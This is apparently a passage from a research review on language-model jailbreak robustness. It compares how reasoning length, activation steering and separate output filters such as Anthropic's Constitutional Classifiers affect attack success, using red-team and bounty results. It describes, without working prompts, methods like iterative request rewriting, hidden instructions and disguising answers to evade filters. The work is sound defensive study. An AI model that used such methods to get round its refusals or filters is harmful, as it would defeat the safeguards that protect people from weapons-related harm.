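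These experiments tested whether the model obeyed an explicit instruction, not whether it refused harmful requests. On harmful requests, more reasoning helped substantially against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but made little difference against a program that revised its request up to 25 times and usually succeeded within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to ambiguity. The program often removed any sign of bad intent, so an answer might no longer break the model's rules, although the automatic judge still counted it as harmful.

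They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest, though each average is based on only 20 successful prompts. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36 percent worked at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest, with nearly all of the drop occurring by the third level.

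Later work on open models found less benefit for refusal. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, limited the reasoning of 12 models to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With the longest limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75 percent of instructions hidden in other text, up from 35 percent with the shortest. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent at every limit. If harmful text in the reasoning also counted as a failure, longer reasoning made the models less safe, because such text could appear in any of the additional tokens.

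Reasoning also helps less if the model cannot interpret the input properly. On images altered to cause mistakes, a version of o1 that accepts images still failed 39 percent of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues argue in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that reasoning adds most to models that already have some resistance to the attack. In their tests on altered images, telling the model to ignore the attacker's text helped a model with extensive adversarial training, made almost no difference to one with less, and did not help one without any. They tested images rather than refusals, but their results may explain why reasoning cannot replace training.

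Longer reasoning weakened refusals in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so it probably helps only when the model uses it to examine the request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested GPT-oss-20b on harmful requests that it had to infer from a long context. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high lengthened the model's reasoning from about 300 to about 3,900 characters and increased the share of safe answers from 7 to 76 percent. The share of cases in which the model inferred the request but did not identify it as harmful fell from 72.7 to 13.0 percent.

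The effort setting made no clear difference when an attack made the model do unrelated work. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on GPT-5-mini, that attack succeeded on 72 percent of requests at minimal effort, 76 percent at low and 68 percent at high. The settings differed by only two or four of the 50 requests. In o1, Zaremba and colleagues found that at all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. They suspect the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult inputs might cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

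Reasoning can also preserve a decision once the model has reached it. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered the activations of a distilled DeepSeek model to reverse its refusals. This reversed 39 percent of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning in the context and 70 percent when they removed it. When they let the model write new reasoning under steering, 94 percent were reversed. After they switched the steering off, the new reasoning alone retained 48 percent of that effect. This comes close to the missing test of entrenchment, since the changed state partly outlasted its cause, although the cause was steering rather than a jailbreak. Reasoning can therefore strengthen a refusal or sustain compliance, depending on which it supports.

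### Why a separate filter is different

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns a single model, whose ill-behaved part gains weight as the prompt grows. A filter is a second system that judges text instead of continuing it. A prompt that makes the main model comply need not change the filter's verdict, particularly if the filter reads only the answer. An attack then has to defeat both:

P(success) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses the answer, if the model complies).

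A strong enough prompt can bring the probability that the model gives a harmful answer close to 1 without changing the probability that the filter misses it. If the filter misses 5 percent of harmful answers whatever the prompt, the success rate for a single attempt cannot exceed 5 percent. The last column of the first table shows this kind of ceiling.

The ceiling holds only while the attacker cannot raise the filter's miss rate, for example by having the model disguise its answer. A filter that also reads the prompt can recognise more disguises, but it is then exposed to text the attacker wrote. Repeated attempts can also get past a filter whose misses are random. Ball and colleagues proved that some constructed models can defeat every filter that runs much faster than the model, which is another reason not to treat the ceiling as guaranteed.

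### Published results and costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, then used language models to generate training examples from those rules. One filter checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Sharma and colleagues report that the second filter helps defend against both many-shot prompts and optimised strings, as expected if it does not depend on how the attacker obtained the answer.

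Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But that version also refused too many harmless requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14 percent without filters. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. These modest increases were measured on a different version from the one used in the long human test.

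A year later, Anthropic researchers replaced the pair with a filter that reads each answer together with its prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Filter | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Per million queries |
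|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first check, then combined filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |

The combined filter had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older pair, but with only two vulnerabilities, chance could easily explain the gap. The protected models also differed between tests, and the third test used different questions and rewards. The results are better evidence that adding a lightweight first check did not make the system much weaker. That version cut the compute used for filtering by a factor of 5.4. An updated second filter would have cut it by a factor of 3 on its own, and the rest of the saving came from sending that filter only about a tenth of the traffic.

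The final system reduces compute further by using probes that read the main model's own activations. The attacker's prompt also shapes those activations, so the filter is less independent of the model. However, Cao and colleagues found that a probe could still detect harmful requests after refusals had weakened, which suggests that the filter and the refusals need not fail together. In ordinary use, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as the combined filter. If 23.7 percent is a fair estimate of the original overhead, the new overhead would be around 1 percent.

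In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that the breaking point is high, measured in human effort, but it does not show that the attacks' success rate has a ceiling. To test for one, researchers would have to strengthen the same attacks step by step with the filter switched on and check whether the success rate stopped rising.

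Attackers have defeated filters of this kind too. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version whose first check uses little compute, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Their filters covered only a narrow set of weapons-related requests, so they offer little protection against other harms.
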